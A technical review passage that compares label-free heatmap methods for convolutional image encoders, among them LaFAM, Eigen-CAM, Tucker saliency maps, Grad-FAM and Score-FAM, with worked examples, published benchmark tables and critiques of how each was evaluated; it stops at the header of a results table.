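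If the embedding is first scaled to unit length, as is common before comparing images, its mean coordinate is highest when all the coordinates are equal. Grad-CAM therefore gives positive weights to channels with smaller coordinates and negative weights to those with larger ones. For the embedding (2, 3), the channel weights are in the ratio 3 to −2. The weighted sum of the feature maps is proportional to (24, −8, −4, −12), and the ReLU sets every value except the top left to zero.

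The weights also differ at earlier layers of the network, where the gradient passes through more convolutions and depends on the image. Some convolutional encoders have no ReLU before the pooling, so positive and negative activations can cancel in the mean map. Grad-CAM's ReLU then sets any position with a negative total to zero.

### LaFAM

Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), in *LaFAM*, use the mean map directly as a heatmap. The name stands for Label-free Activation Map. They don't derive it from Grad-CAM. Their argument is that the deeper layers of a convolutional network already develop detectors for objects, so the raw activations should show where the objects are. The method works as follows:

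1. Run the image through the network once and record the feature maps of a chosen convolutional layer.
2. Average the maps over channels to get $\bar A$.
3. Subtract the smallest value and divide by the range, so that the values run from 0 to 1.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

In the example, the mean map (4, 2, 1, 3) becomes (1, 0.33, 0, 0.67). With a 7×7 grid and a 224×224 image, each value covers a 32×32 pixel block, so LaFAM cannot show fine detail. Karjauv and Albayrak suggest that layer-wise relevance propagation could carry the values back to earlier layers with finer grids, but have not tested this.

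The subtraction in the third step removes the contribution of any channel with the same activation everywhere, since that channel only adds a constant. But after rescaling, every heatmap reaches 1 somewhere, even if the network responded almost evenly to the whole image. A mean map of (3.01, 3, 3, 3) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). The subtraction also raises the sparseness score, from 0.25 to 0.42 in the earlier example, so scores can only be compared between methods that rescale their heatmaps in the same way.

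### Several objects in one heatmap

The unscaled result (8, 4, 2, 6) is the sum of the "cat" heatmap (8, 0, 0, 0) and the "dog" heatmap (0, 4, 2, 6). A classifier separates the two animals by giving one of the channels a negative weight. Equal weighting has no negative weights, so channels that respond to grass, a fence or a watermark add to the heatmap just as those that respond to the animals do.

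Channels with large activations also dominate the mean map. If every value in $A^1$ is multiplied by ten, a linear probe can divide its weight for that channel by ten, leaving its class scores and class heatmaps unchanged. But the mean map changes to (40, 2, 1, 3), which LaFAM rescales to about (1, 0.03, 0, 0.05), and the dog almost disappears. Scaling each map to the same maximum before averaging would prevent this, but a map with only faint, noisy activations would then count as much as any other.

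Karjauv and Albayrak regard the mixing of objects as an advantage, especially when a classifier is wrong. In the example, the dog's score is 1 and the cat's is −1, so the classifier predicts "dog". If the correct label is "cat", Grad-CAM for the predicted class leaves the top left dark, whereas LaFAM is brightest there. They show similar cases from a ResNet-50 trained with labels, including a bee classified as a daisy and a Madagascar cat classified as thatch. In these cases, Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong region and LaFAM covered the labelled object. They suggest that the network may have found the right object while another object in the scene produced a higher score.

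This is a reasonable use of the method, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM failed. If the network predicted "daisy" because of the flower, a heatmap that highlights the flower explains the prediction correctly, even though the prediction is wrong. One can also run Grad-CAM for "bee". LaFAM cannot produce separate heatmaps for the two classes, because its heatmap doesn't depend on the classifier's weights.

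An encoder makes no prediction that could be wrong, so the argument applies to it less strongly. A heatmap of everything the network responds to is a useful overview when nobody knows which classes to ask about. It's less useful for explaining why a search returned a particular photograph, because if the photograph contains two objects, the heatmap can't show which one made its embedding similar to the query's.

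### How LaFAM performs

Karjauv and Albayrak tested the method on ResNet-50 networks with object outlines from PASCAL VOC and from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet in which people have outlined the objects. They compared it with Grad-CAM on a classifier and with the masking method RELAX on SimCLR and SwAV. Grad-CAM explained the class that the network predicted. All scores are in percent:

| Encoder and method | Pointing game, ImageNet-S | Pointing game, VOC | Relevance rank, ImageNet-S | Relevance rank, VOC | Sparseness, ImageNet-S | Sparseness, VOC |
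|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Grad-CAM | 94.00 | 90.83 | 62.22 | 53.53 | 42.74 | 44.39 |
| Supervised, LaFAM | 90.67 | 91.23 | 59.50 | 53.94 | 34.82 | 36.20 |
| SimCLR, RELAX | 88.29 | 91.63 | 58.13 | 54.55 | 35.26 | 36.04 |
| SimCLR, LaFAM | 92.14 | 94.68 | 61.44 | 58.73 | 49.70 | 51.00 |
| SwAV, RELAX | 85.47 | 82.73 | 53.64 | 46.40 | 31.49 | 32.36 |
| SwAV, LaFAM | 89.90 | 93.62 | 64.69 | 61.05 | 39.92 | 41.61 |

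For the supervised network, the class weights improve the pointing game score by only about three percentage points on ImageNet-S. On VOC, LaFAM is ahead by 0.4 points, or about three of the 753 images. Finding the main object in these photographs evidently requires very little class information.

For both self-supervised encoders, LaFAM scores higher than RELAX on every measure, including three that the table leaves out. One of those three is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a heatmap's values separate object pixels from the rest. Chance is 50%. On ImageNet-S, LaFAM's AUC is 81.28% for SimCLR and 83.03% for SwAV, compared with 76.49% and 70.13% for RELAX. LaFAM also needs only one forward pass, while RELAX needs one for every mask.

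RELAX used 2,048 masks in these tests, one for each feature map of the last layer, instead of the 3,000 in its original experiments. At a probability of 0.99, this raises RELAX's error bound from about 0.030 to 0.036, so the smaller number of masks probably explains little of the gap. However, Karjauv and Albayrak expect that more masks and smaller cells would improve RELAX but require more computation.

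A more serious limitation is the choice of images. Karjauv and Albayrak discarded every outline image that contained more than one class, leaving 11,294 images from ImageNet-S and 753 from VOC, so the scores can't show whether mixing several objects helps or harms. The evidence for this supposed advantage is a handful of examples, some of them misclassified images and others scenes with two objects.

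The LaFAM paper also interprets sparseness scores inconsistently. It takes higher sparseness than RELAX as a sign that LaFAM's heatmaps are more precise and focused, but lower sparseness than Grad-CAM as a sign that they capture a broader range of features. Either interpretation may be right, but the scores alone can't show which. The paper also doesn't report results for a fixed bright spot in the middle of every image, which could score well because photographers tend to centre their subject.

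These results conflict with those in *RELAX*, where equally weighted Grad-CAM scored only 57.0% in the pointing game for SimCLR on VOC. If both experiments used the last layer, then by the algebra above this heatmap and LaFAM's are the same apart from rescaling, yet LaFAM scores 94.68%. Differences in the images explain some of the gap, since RELAX's score also rose between the two experiments, from 85.2% to 91.63%, but they can hardly explain nearly 38 points. More likely, the two computations differ, for example because one used another layer or rescaled each coordinate's heatmap before averaging. Until someone reruns both, the 57.0% is weak evidence against averaging the feature maps.

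### Eigen-CAM

Equal weights do not depend on the image, but one can derive weights that do, without a target, by looking for structure in the activations. Removing the gradients is not enough, because a gradient-free method such as *Score-CAM* still needs a class. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) describes how *Score-CAM* covers the image with a mask made from each feature map and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight.

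Eigen-CAM needs neither. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, arrange the activations of the last convolutional layer in a matrix O, which we can write with one row per position and one column per channel. They then apply singular value decomposition, which factors the matrix as

$$O = U\Sigma V^{T}.$$

The columns of V are lists of channel weights, in order of importance. The heatmap uses the first column, $v_1$:

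$$L = O\,v_1 = \sum_k v_{1k}\,A^k.$$

Among all weight vectors with Euclidean norm 1, $v_1$ maximizes the sum of the heatmap's squared values. Channels that are strongly active in the same places get large weights.

In the two-map example, the squared values of $A^1$ sum to 64 and those of $A^2$ to 56. Because the maps don't overlap, the best choice is to put all the weight on the map with the larger sum. Eigen-CAM therefore gives (8, 0, 0, 0), which leaves out the dog even though it accounts for 47% of the combined total. The dog appears only in the second component, (0, 4, 2, 6). If the bottom right activation rose from 6 to 7, the sum for $A^2$ would be 69, and the heatmap would show only the dog. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin likewise show two photographs in which the first and second components highlight different categories.

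Eigen-CAM has an advantage over the plain average because rotating the channels also rotates $v_1$, which leaves the heatmap unchanged except possibly for its sign. In the quarter-turn example, where the mean map changed completely, Eigen-CAM still gives (8, 0, 0, 0). Rescaling individual channels can still change the heatmap.

If the encoder ends in global average pooling, the average of the Eigen-CAM heatmap over all positions is $v_1 \cdot f(x)$, which is 2 in the example. Eigen-CAM therefore produces the map that CAM would produce for a classifier with weights $v_1$. But these weights differ from image to image, and the strongest pattern of activations may not be the one that matters for a later task. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* similarly notes that, for classifiers, Eigen-CAM doesn't reflect the contribution to the prediction.

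### The sign problem

A singular vector has no fixed sign, so $v_1$ and $-v_1$ are equally valid. In practice, common software changes the method slightly. The projection routine in aitlas, a toolbox for satellite images with code based on the pytorch-grad-cam library, subtracts each feature map's mean before the decomposition because, according to a comment in the code, the result is otherwise negative. A later step sets negative values to zero.

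After centring, the two example maps are (6, −2, −2, −2) and (−3, 1, −1, 3). The first singular vector is about (0.87, −0.50), and the heatmap is (6.7, −2.2, −1.2, −3.2). Setting negative values to zero leaves only the cat, at the top left. If the singular vector has the opposite sign, the same step leaves (0, 2.2, 1.2, 3.2), which is the dog. The decomposition routine's arbitrary choice of sign therefore determines which animal the user sees. *PyTorch library for CAM methods* (Gildenblat and contributors, 2021) lists SegEigenCAM, a later variant for image segmentation that corrects the sign.

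### Eigen-CAM's results

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin tested Eigen-CAM with classifiers on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They kept the part of each heatmap above a threshold of 5 to 15% of the maximum, drew a box around its largest connected region, and compared this with the human-drawn box around the object. For VGG-16, Eigen-CAM had an error of 47.67%, compared with 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 55.22% for the best earlier method. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, its error was 11 to 12 points lower than that of the best earlier method. The reduction was only 0.3 points for DenseNet-121, and for ResNet-101 the older CAM had a lower error than Eigen-CAM, 48.34% compared with 55.26%.

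The methods in these comparisons were scored differently. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin took most of the other methods' figures from an earlier paper and state that those methods were scored only on correct predictions, while Eigen-CAM was scored on every image. ImageNet's standard localisation benchmark counts a wrong label as an error even if the box is right. If the older figures follow that rule, part of Eigen-CAM's lead comes from its boxes being scored regardless of the predicted label. The threshold also varied between networks.

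Bany Muhammad and Yeasin also altered two images with DeepFool, a method that makes tiny changes to an image until a classifier mislabels it. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, but Eigen-CAM's hardly did. They call this robustness and infer that the alterations mainly affect the classification layers. But a heatmap that stays the same while the output changes can't explain the change. If a similar alteration moved an encoder's embedding a long way, a user would want the heatmap to show it.

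### Tucker saliency maps

Eigen-CAM keeps only one component, so it can miss much of what the feature maps contain. *CNN Interpretability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues, 2025; first described in a 2024 preprint) proposes two changes.

One option is to replace Eigen-CAM's singular value decomposition with a Tucker decomposition, as the Tucker Saliency Map (TSM) does. Eigen-CAM flattens the rows and columns of the grid into a single list of positions, while Tucker decomposition treats the activations as a three-dimensional block of channels, rows and columns, and finds a separate set of vectors for each dimension. TSM weights the feature maps by the first channel vector, adds them up and takes the absolute value at each position.

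The other change is to use every component. The multivector version, MTSM, makes one map per channel vector and adds them, with weights that depend on the singular values $\sigma_i$:

$$L = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\,\Big|\sum_k v_{ik}\,A^k\Big|.$$

The same formula with ordinary singular vectors gives Multivec-EigenCAM. In the two-map example without centring, $\sigma_1$ is 8 and $\sigma_2$ is about 7.5, so the dog's map gets a weight of 0.94. The result is (8, 3.7, 1.9, 5.6), which is almost the plain average again.

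Bouayed and colleagues report that TSM improves on Eigen-CAM by roughly 50%, and that MTSM gives the best results on self-supervised models. The preprint covers four self-supervised ResNet-50s and one self-supervised ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The researchers measured overlap with the outlined objects in VOC by keeping the part of each heatmap above 0.5 and dividing the area it shared with the objects by the total area that either covered. Scores ranged from 21% to 26% for Eigen-CAM, 28% to 40% for TSM and 34% to 41% for MTSM.

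Another test uses the encoder directly. It multiplies each image by its heatmap and measures the squared distance between the old and new embeddings. MTSM reduced this distance by 52% to 72% compared with Eigen-CAM, so the regions it kept preserved more of the embedding. However, the test favors broad heatmaps, since a heatmap with the value 1 everywhere would leave the image unchanged and get a perfect score, and MTSM's heatmaps are broader by design. A related test measures how far a class probability falls after the same masking. It has the same bias, and the probability comes from a separate classifier trained with labels.

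The Tucker decomposition is probably not the reason for TSM's improvement. The standard way to compute its channel vectors is to flatten the block into a matrix of channels by positions, the same matrix Eigen-CAM uses, and take the singular vectors. The arrangement of rows and columns could affect the channel vectors only if the decomposition discarded some of the row or column vectors, and the preprint's code keeps them all. Without centring, the first channel vector should therefore match Eigen-CAM's, up to its sign.

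The code differs from Eigen-CAM in other ways that could explain the results. TSM doesn't centre the feature maps, and it takes absolute values, which removes the sign problem. The printed code also appears to read a row of the channel matrix, although the vectors are stored as columns. If so, its weights are not the first channel vector. A fair test of the decomposition would compare TSM with an uncentred Eigen-CAM that also takes absolute values, but the preprint has no such comparison.

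One example from the preprint suggests that these heatmaps do reflect how a network was trained. In a photograph of a gymnast, the classifiers' maps covered the gymnast and the balance beam, while the self-supervised encoders' maps also covered the crowd. Bouayed and colleagues explain that the background helps these encoders tell images apart but is mostly unnecessary for classification. This explanation is plausible but rests on very few pictures.

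MTSM takes about 2.5 times as long to compute as Eigen-CAM. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how MTSM compares with the plain average, which takes less computation than either. The preprint compares its methods only with Eigen-CAM on self-supervised encoders, and Karjauv and Albayrak did not test LaFAM against Eigen-CAM, so neither experiment shows this.

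## Weighting feature maps by the embedding itself

The embedding itself can also supply the weights. In an encoder that ends in global average pooling, each coordinate of the embedding is the mean of one feature map, so it measures how strongly that channel responds to the image. In *FAM* (Feature Activation Mapping, 2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues weight each map by the corresponding coordinate.

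They developed the method for person re-identification, finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. A network embeds a query picture, and a search ranks a gallery of other pictures by their similarity to it. Engineers often train these networks as classifiers with one class per person, but the people in the test pictures never occur in the training set, so the class layer has no weights for them. Wu and colleagues show that when a class-based method uses the most similar training identities instead, the heatmap covers only what the test person shares with each of them, such as an umbrella, trousers or shoes.

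### Heatmaps for pairs of images

Earlier methods for re-identification took the weights from a second image. In a Ranking Activation Map, or RAM, from Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Rich Feature Discovery with Class Activation Maps Augmentation for Person Re-Identification* (2019), the embedding of one image weights the feature maps of the other. If v is the embedding of the image to explain and g is the embedding of the comparison image, the heatmap is

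$$L_{\mathrm{RAM}} = \sum_k \frac{g_k}{\lVert g\rVert}\,A^k.$$

As in CAM, changing the order of summation shows that the mean of this heatmap over all positions is $v\cdot g/\lVert g\rVert$, the cosine similarity of the two images multiplied by the length of $v$. RAM therefore divides the similarity among the positions of the image.

The heatmap depends heavily on the comparison image. In the two-map example, v is (2, 3). A comparison image with the embedding (4, 1) gives a heatmap proportional to $4A^1 + A^2 = (32, 4, 2, 6)$, which peaks at the top left. A comparison image with the embedding (1, 4) gives one proportional to (8, 16, 8, 24), which peaks at the bottom right. Wu and colleagues found the same effect in a real query, where a person's shoes had high values in the comparison with the second-ranked gallery picture and low values in the others.

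Each of these heatmaps can correctly explain one similarity, since the shoes may well have mattered for one match and not for another. But a user who wants to know what the embedding of a single picture contains has no reason to prefer any one comparison, and may not have a suitable second picture.

*ES-Net* (Shen, Zhao et al., 2021) extends the idea to other architectures and layers with CG-RAM (Confidence Gradient-weighted RAM). CG-RAM multiplies each activation by the gradient of the cosine similarity at that position, sums over the channels and applies a ReLU. Unlike Grad-CAM, it doesn't average the gradient over each map first, though this makes no difference for an encoder with global average pooling.

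Using the cosine changes the weights considerably. Its gradient with respect to the embedding is

$$\nabla_v \cos(v,g) = \frac{1}{\lVert v\rVert}\left(\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert} - \cos(v,g)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\right).$$

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* that this vector is perpendicular to v, and that its length is the sine of the angle between the two embeddings divided by the length of v. For the comparison image (4, 1), the channel weights are in the ratio 3 to −2. The weighted sum is proportional to (24, −8, −4, −12), and only the top-left position remains after the ReLU. For (1, 4), all the signs flip and the ReLU leaves values proportional to (0, 8, 4, 12), so the two heatmaps highlight no positions in common.

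With global average pooling, CG-RAM's values add up to zero before the ReLU because the gradient is perpendicular to the embedding. Its positive values therefore show where a stronger response would make the first image more like the second, not what the two images have in common. The second image (4, 1) has relatively more "cat" than the first (2, 3), so CG-RAM highlights the cat and removes the dog, even though the dog's channel also contributes to the similarity.

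### Comparing an image with itself

Wu and colleagues replaced the second image with the first. They reasoned that when two images are almost the same, RAM's highest values should fall on the regions that matter most to the embedding, and that using identical images should strengthen this connection.

RAM's target is $g\cdot f(x)/\lVert g\rVert$. Setting g to f(x) gives

$$\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert} = \lVert f(x)\rVert,$$

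so the target is the length of the embedding. Grad-FAM then follows the steps of Grad-CAM, with this length in place of the class score:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial \lVert f(x)\rVert}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The derivative of the length with respect to coordinate k is $v_k/\lVert v\rVert$. With global average pooling, $v_k$ is the mean of map k, and the channel weight becomes

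$$\alpha_k = \frac{v_k}{Z\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Each map's weight is therefore proportional to its mean activation. In the example, the weights are in the ratio 2 to 3, and the heatmap is proportional to $2A^1 + 3A^2 = (16, 12, 6, 18)$. Equal weighting gave (8, 4, 2, 6), so the peak moves from the top left to the bottom right. With the exact weights, the heatmap is about (1.11, 0.83, 0.42, 1.25). These values sum to 3.61, the length of the embedding.

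For encoders of this type, Yang and colleagues had already defined the same heatmap as RAM for a query compared with itself, and they displayed such maps beside their ranking lists. Wu and colleagues contributed the gradient version, which works for other architectures, and the idea of using the result to explain an embedding on its own.

Because rotation preserves length, Grad-FAM avoids the main weakness of equal weighting. After the quarter turn that changes (2, 3) to (−3, 2), the heatmap is still (16, 12, 6, 18). However, Grad-FAM is more sensitive than equal weighting to the scale of individual channels. Multiplying every value in $A^1$ by ten also multiplies its weight by ten, so its contribution grows a hundredfold. The heatmap becomes (1600, 12, 6, 18), and the dog practically disappears.

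*Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhu, Yang and Chen, 2019) divides the similarity of two images among pairs of positions, one from each image, which helps explain why the peak moved. Each pair contributes the inner product of the activations at its two positions, taken over all channels. When the image is compared with itself, the top left, with activations (8, 0), contributes 64 when paired with itself and nothing when paired with the other three positions. The bottom right, with activations (0, 6), contributes 36 with itself, 24 with the top right and 12 with the bottom left, for a total of 72. Dividing 64 and 72 by the four positions gives the 16 and 18 in the heatmap.

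So half the value at the bottom right comes from other positions with the same feature. Grad-FAM gives extra weight to whatever covers a large part of the image. This helps when the object fills the frame, as a person usually does in the closely cropped pictures used for re-identification. In a photograph of a small bird against a hedge, the hedge may get more weight than the bird.

### Why cosine similarity can't be the target

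Re-identification usually ranks pictures by cosine similarity, so the cosine between an image and itself might look like a more natural target than the length. But its gradient is always zero. Keep a fixed copy u of the embedding and differentiate cos(v, u) with respect to v. At the image itself, v equals u and the cosine is 1, so the gradient formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{\lVert v\rVert}\left(\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} - 1\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\right) = 0.$$

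The cosine similarity between an image's embedding and a fixed copy of itself is 1, the maximum, so its gradient with respect to the embedding is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to every activation is also zero, and so is every channel weight, whatever the architecture. Letting both copies vary doesn't help, because their cosine is then always 1.

In floating-point arithmetic, a gradient that should be exactly zero may come out as a tiny number. Rescaling the heatmap to a maximum of 1 would then magnify the rounding errors until they look like an explanation.

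Wu and colleagues also attribute CG-RAM's unreliability for very similar pictures to the vanishing gradient. This is probably only part of the reason, since rescaling the heatmap cancels the gradient's overall size. The gradient's direction is still a problem because it depends only on the differences between the two embeddings, which may be little more than noise for near-duplicates.

The zero comes from the cosine's denominator. If the lengths are held constant during differentiation, only the inner product in the numerator varies, and at the image itself its gradient points along v, just as Grad-FAM's does. Zhu and colleagues keep the lengths out of their decomposition in the same way. (The inner product can also be the target for Integrated Gradients.)

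When the target is the embedding's length, the attribution explains a quantity that a search by cosine similarity ignores. Draganov and colleagues found that this length still carries information in encoders trained with cosine-based losses. They trained SimCLR and SimSiam, another self-supervised method, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Embeddings of pictures from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, were shorter on average than those of CIFAR-10 pictures. Nearest-neighbour classification was also more accurate for longer embeddings. The researchers conclude that an embedding's direction represents its content and its length represents the network's confidence in that content.

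On this reading, Grad-FAM highlights the regions that make an image look familiar to the network. But their analysis concerns the vector that enters the loss, and most users keep the vector from before the projection head, where length may be less closely tied to familiarity.

### Score-FAM

Wu and colleagues' second method, Score-FAM, uses cosine similarity without differentiating it. It adapts *Score-CAM*, replacing the class score with the similarity between the embeddings of a masked image and the original:

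1. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Use it as a mask that keeps the image where the map is high and substitutes a heavily blurred copy where it is low.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the embedding of the masked image and that of the original.
4. Subtract the similarity between the fully blurred image and the original.
5. Turn the results $S_k$ into channel weights with a softmax, add up the weighted feature maps and apply a ReLU.

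The weights are

$$a_k = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_h e^{S_h}}.$$

Subtracting the blurred image's similarity in step 4 has no effect on the heatmap. It lowers every $S_k$ by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output.

For the two-map example, assume that masking a position reduces its activations in proportion and that the blurred image produces none. The mask from $A^1$ keeps only the cat, which gives an embedding along the first axis and a similarity of 0.55. The mask from $A^2$ keeps only the dog and gives a similarity of 0.83. The softmax converts these similarities to weights of 0.43 and 0.57, which give a heatmap of about (3.4, 2.3, 1.1, 3.4). The cat and the brightest part of the dog have almost equal values, so the result falls between those of equal weighting and Grad-FAM.

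The softmax keeps the weights close together. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the largest weight is at most $e^2$, about 7.4, times the smallest. If no coordinate is negative, the limit is $e$, about 2.7. Grad-FAM has no such limit, and its weights can be zero for some channels and large for others. Score-FAM is therefore much closer to a plain average of the feature maps than a reader would expect from its name and procedure.

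Score-FAM is also slow because it needs a forward pass for every feature map, or 2,048 passes for the last layer of a ResNet-50. On Wu and colleagues' hardware, it took 9.69 seconds per image, compared with 0.05 seconds for Grad-FAM.

### Results on person re-identification

Wu and colleagues tested both methods with ResNet-50 networks on Market1501 and CUHK03. Market1501 contains 32,668 pictures from six cameras, with 751 people in the training set and 750 others in the test set. CUHK03 has 14,096 pictures of 1,467 people. The networks learned from identity labels, so they are not self-supervised encoders. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM explained the predicted training identity, while RAM and CG-RAM compared each query with its top-ranked gallery picture.

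The tests use the heatmap to mask the query. Regions with values of at least 0.6 stay as they are, those between 0.3 and 0.6 keep 90% of the original, and a blurred copy replaces the rest. The researchers then computed three scores:

- **Similarity drop** is the loss of average similarity to the gallery pictures of the same person, as a percentage of the loss from blurring the whole query.
- **Precision drop** is the same measure for average precision, which summarises how high the correct pictures rank in the search results.
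- **Precision increase** is the percentage of queries for which masking improves the ranking.

Lower is better for the two drops.

| Method | Similarity drop, Market1501 | Similarity drop, CUHK03 | Precision drop, Market1501 | Precision drop, CUHK03 | Precision increase, Market1501 | Precision increase, CUHK03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-FAM | 16.57 | 17.49 | 17.01 | 28.68 | 30.26 | 38.86 |
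| Grad-FAM | 28.28 | 33.11 | 35.14 | 47.55 | 15.97 | 24.86 |
| RAM | 29.65 | 35.88 | 38.45 | 51.32 | 14.61 | 22.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.08 | 56.97 | 77.18 | 74.53 | 2.49 | 8.57 |
| Score-CAM | 54.07 | 51.27 | 67.41 | 62.62 | 7.66 | 18.07 |
| CG-RAM | 57.95 | 59.63 | 79.05 | 77.73 | 2.70 | 7.64 |

The two class-based methods do badly, which confirms that class weights for other people are a poor substitute when a person has none of their own. CG-RAM has the largest drops, which is expected if it highlights differences instead of shared features.

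Grad-FAM is only slightly better than RAM, as expected in this test, because the top-ranked picture usually shows the same person and has a similar embedding. With a comparable ResNet-50, Shen and colleagues ranked the right person first for 93.9% of the Market1501 queries. Grad-FAM's practical advantage is that it needs no second picture.

Score-FAM's lead is large, but the similarity drop test suits it unusually well, because Score-FAM chooses its weights using almost the same measure, the cosine similarity after blurring parts of the image. The test also favours broad heatmaps, as the masking tests of the Tucker maps did. The precision increase is harder to inflate with a broad heatmap, because an unchanged query scores zero, but a heatmap that alters the image only slightly could still improve some rankings by chance.

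Wu and colleagues conclude that the embeddings depend almost entirely on the regions that Score-FAM emphasises. To support this, they would have to compare heatmaps that keep equal areas of the image and include the plain average of the feature maps as a baseline, because Score-FAM's weights are nearly equal. Without that baseline, the benefit of 2,048 extra forward passes is unclear.

In *Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning*, Liao, Akpudo and colleagues (2025) later compared methods using human-drawn boxes instead of masking. They drew boxes around the regions each method highlighted in bird photographs and measured the overlap with the human-drawn ones. For a ResNet-50 trained for image retrieval, the average overlap was 53.4% for Grad-FAM, 53.0% for RAM, 25.2% for CG-RAM and 55.7% for their own method, SFAM. They did not test Score-FAM. SFAM gives high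 weights to channels in which two images have similar values. Its formula divides by the total difference between the embeddings, so it is undefined when an image is compared with itself.

### Other methods with similar names

Liao and colleagues' 2023 Feature Activation Map is also called FAM, but it explains the similarity between two images rather than a single embedding. It weights each channel by the product of the two images' coordinates, divided by the lengths of both embeddings. The method averages these products over several images of one category and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. It therefore needs other images and a category for choosing them.

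*SALVE* (2025) uses the name Grad-FAM for a different method, which makes heatmaps for a single chosen feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method leaves out the final ReLU because these features can be negative.

### A self-supervised encoder

In their one experiment with self-supervised learning, Wu and colleagues trained HRNet-W30, a convolutional network, on ImageNet for 200 epochs with BYOL. BYOL makes the embeddings of two altered copies of an image more similar, without pushing different images apart. They applied Grad-FAM to the same photographs after 80, 140 and 200 epochs. At 80 epochs the heatmaps covered the main objects and much of the background. By 140 epochs the heatmap values in the background had faded, and by 200 the high values were confined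 to a small region.

They present this as a way to watch an encoder learn without training a new classifier at each stage. The pictures suggest that the feature maps changed meaningfully, but the experiment consists of selected examples, with no localisation scores or comparison with another method.

The weighting could also explain the narrowing. Grad-FAM multiplies each map by its own mean, so the heatmap shrinks if a few channels grow much stronger than the rest, even when the other channels still respond to the whole scene. Plotting the unweighted average of the maps at the same three stages would show whether the activations had narrowed.

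### Whether a strongly active channel is an important one

There is a good argument for treating large coordinates as important. Deleting coordinate k from an embedding leaves a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{v_k^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}}.$$

In the example, deleting the first coordinate leaves a similarity of 0.83 to the original embedding, and deleting the second leaves 0.55. The embedding's direction depends most on its largest coordinates, so a heatmap that favours them reflects what determines that direction.

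An embedding's largest coordinate may not distinguish it from other embeddings. Suppose the second coordinate is 3 for every photograph in a collection. It then has no effect on the Euclidean distances between embeddings, and a linear probe can absorb it into the constant term. For a photograph with embedding (2, 3), Grad-FAM still gives the second feature map the larger weight. If the collection's average embedding is (1, 3), subtracting it leaves (1, 0), and using these values as weights gives the heatmap (8, 0, 0, 0). This heatmap shows only the cat, which distinguishes this photograph from the others.

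Some re-identification networks already contain a similar correction. Yang and colleagues' network has a batch normalisation layer, which subtracts each channel's average over the training data and divides by its standard deviation before applying a learned scale and shift. After this layer, a large coordinate tends to mean that the response is unusual for that channel. SimCLR's pooled ResNet-50 features have no such layer after the final ReLU, so a large coordinate may belong to a channel that is large for most images. Good results for self-weighting in re-identification are therefore weak evidence that it would work as well on these encoders.

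Even with the right channel weights, an enlarged feature map may not show where the important pixels are, because enlarging a 7×7 grid assumes that each cell describes the pixels beneath it. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) tested this assumption by changing an image step by step until the activations in one cell approached zero, then recording which pixels had changed. In its ResNet-101 example, some cells depended on a local part, such as a bear's ear, while others drew on much of the body and the background. In two deep face-recognition networks, cells in the top row depended mainly on the centre of the face. These are individual examples, but they mean that a bright cell in any enlarged feature map can reflect pixels far outside its own square.

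## Adding a classifier or using the training loss as the target

Grad-CAM can use an ordinary target supplied from outside the encoder. One option is to train a linear probe on the frozen encoder and explain one of its class scores, but this requires labels again. Another is to differentiate the loss that trained the encoder, which involves other images as well as the one being explained.

### Grad-CAM through a linear probe

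Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, use a probe to compare networks trained with different losses. They argue that Grad-CAM "cannot be applied out-of-the-box" to a contrastive network, because it has no class score to differentiate. Their procedure adds one:

1. Train the encoder with a projection head that maps its pooled features to 128 coordinates, and apply the contrastive loss there.
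2. Discard the projection head and freeze the encoder.
3. Train a linear classifier on the pooled features, using labels.
4. Run an image through the encoder and the classifier, and differentiate the predicted class's score back to the last feature maps.

Gradients pass through the encoder and the classifier as if they were one network. With global average pooling, Grad-CAM again produces the CAM heatmap with negative values removed.

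Arrighi and colleagues trained all their encoders with labels, so none is self-supervised. One group used the supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the embeddings of all images with the same label and pushes the others apart. A second used the triplet loss, which requires an image to be closer to one of its own class than to one of another class, by a set margin. The third consisted of ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. The networks were ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, a set of 66,865 photographs in 50 classes with outlined objects. The study evaluates the heatmaps on five criteria:

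- **Faithfulness:** delete pixels in order of importance and measure the area under the curve of the class output. A low area means that the output fell quickly.
- **Continuity:** add slight noise to the image and measure how similar the heatmap stays.
- **Contrastivity:** compare the heatmap for the predicted class with that for a random other class. Low similarity is better.
- **Complexity:** measure the heatmap's entropy, which is lower when the attribution is concentrated.
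- **Coherence:** compare the heatmap with the outlined object, using the pointing game and the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the outline.

These are the Grad-CAM results, with cross-entropy as CE, supervised contrastive as SC and triplet as T:

| Measure | CIFAR-10, CE | CIFAR-10, SC | CIFAR-10, T | ImageNet-S50, CE | ImageNet-S50, SC | ImageNet-S50, T |
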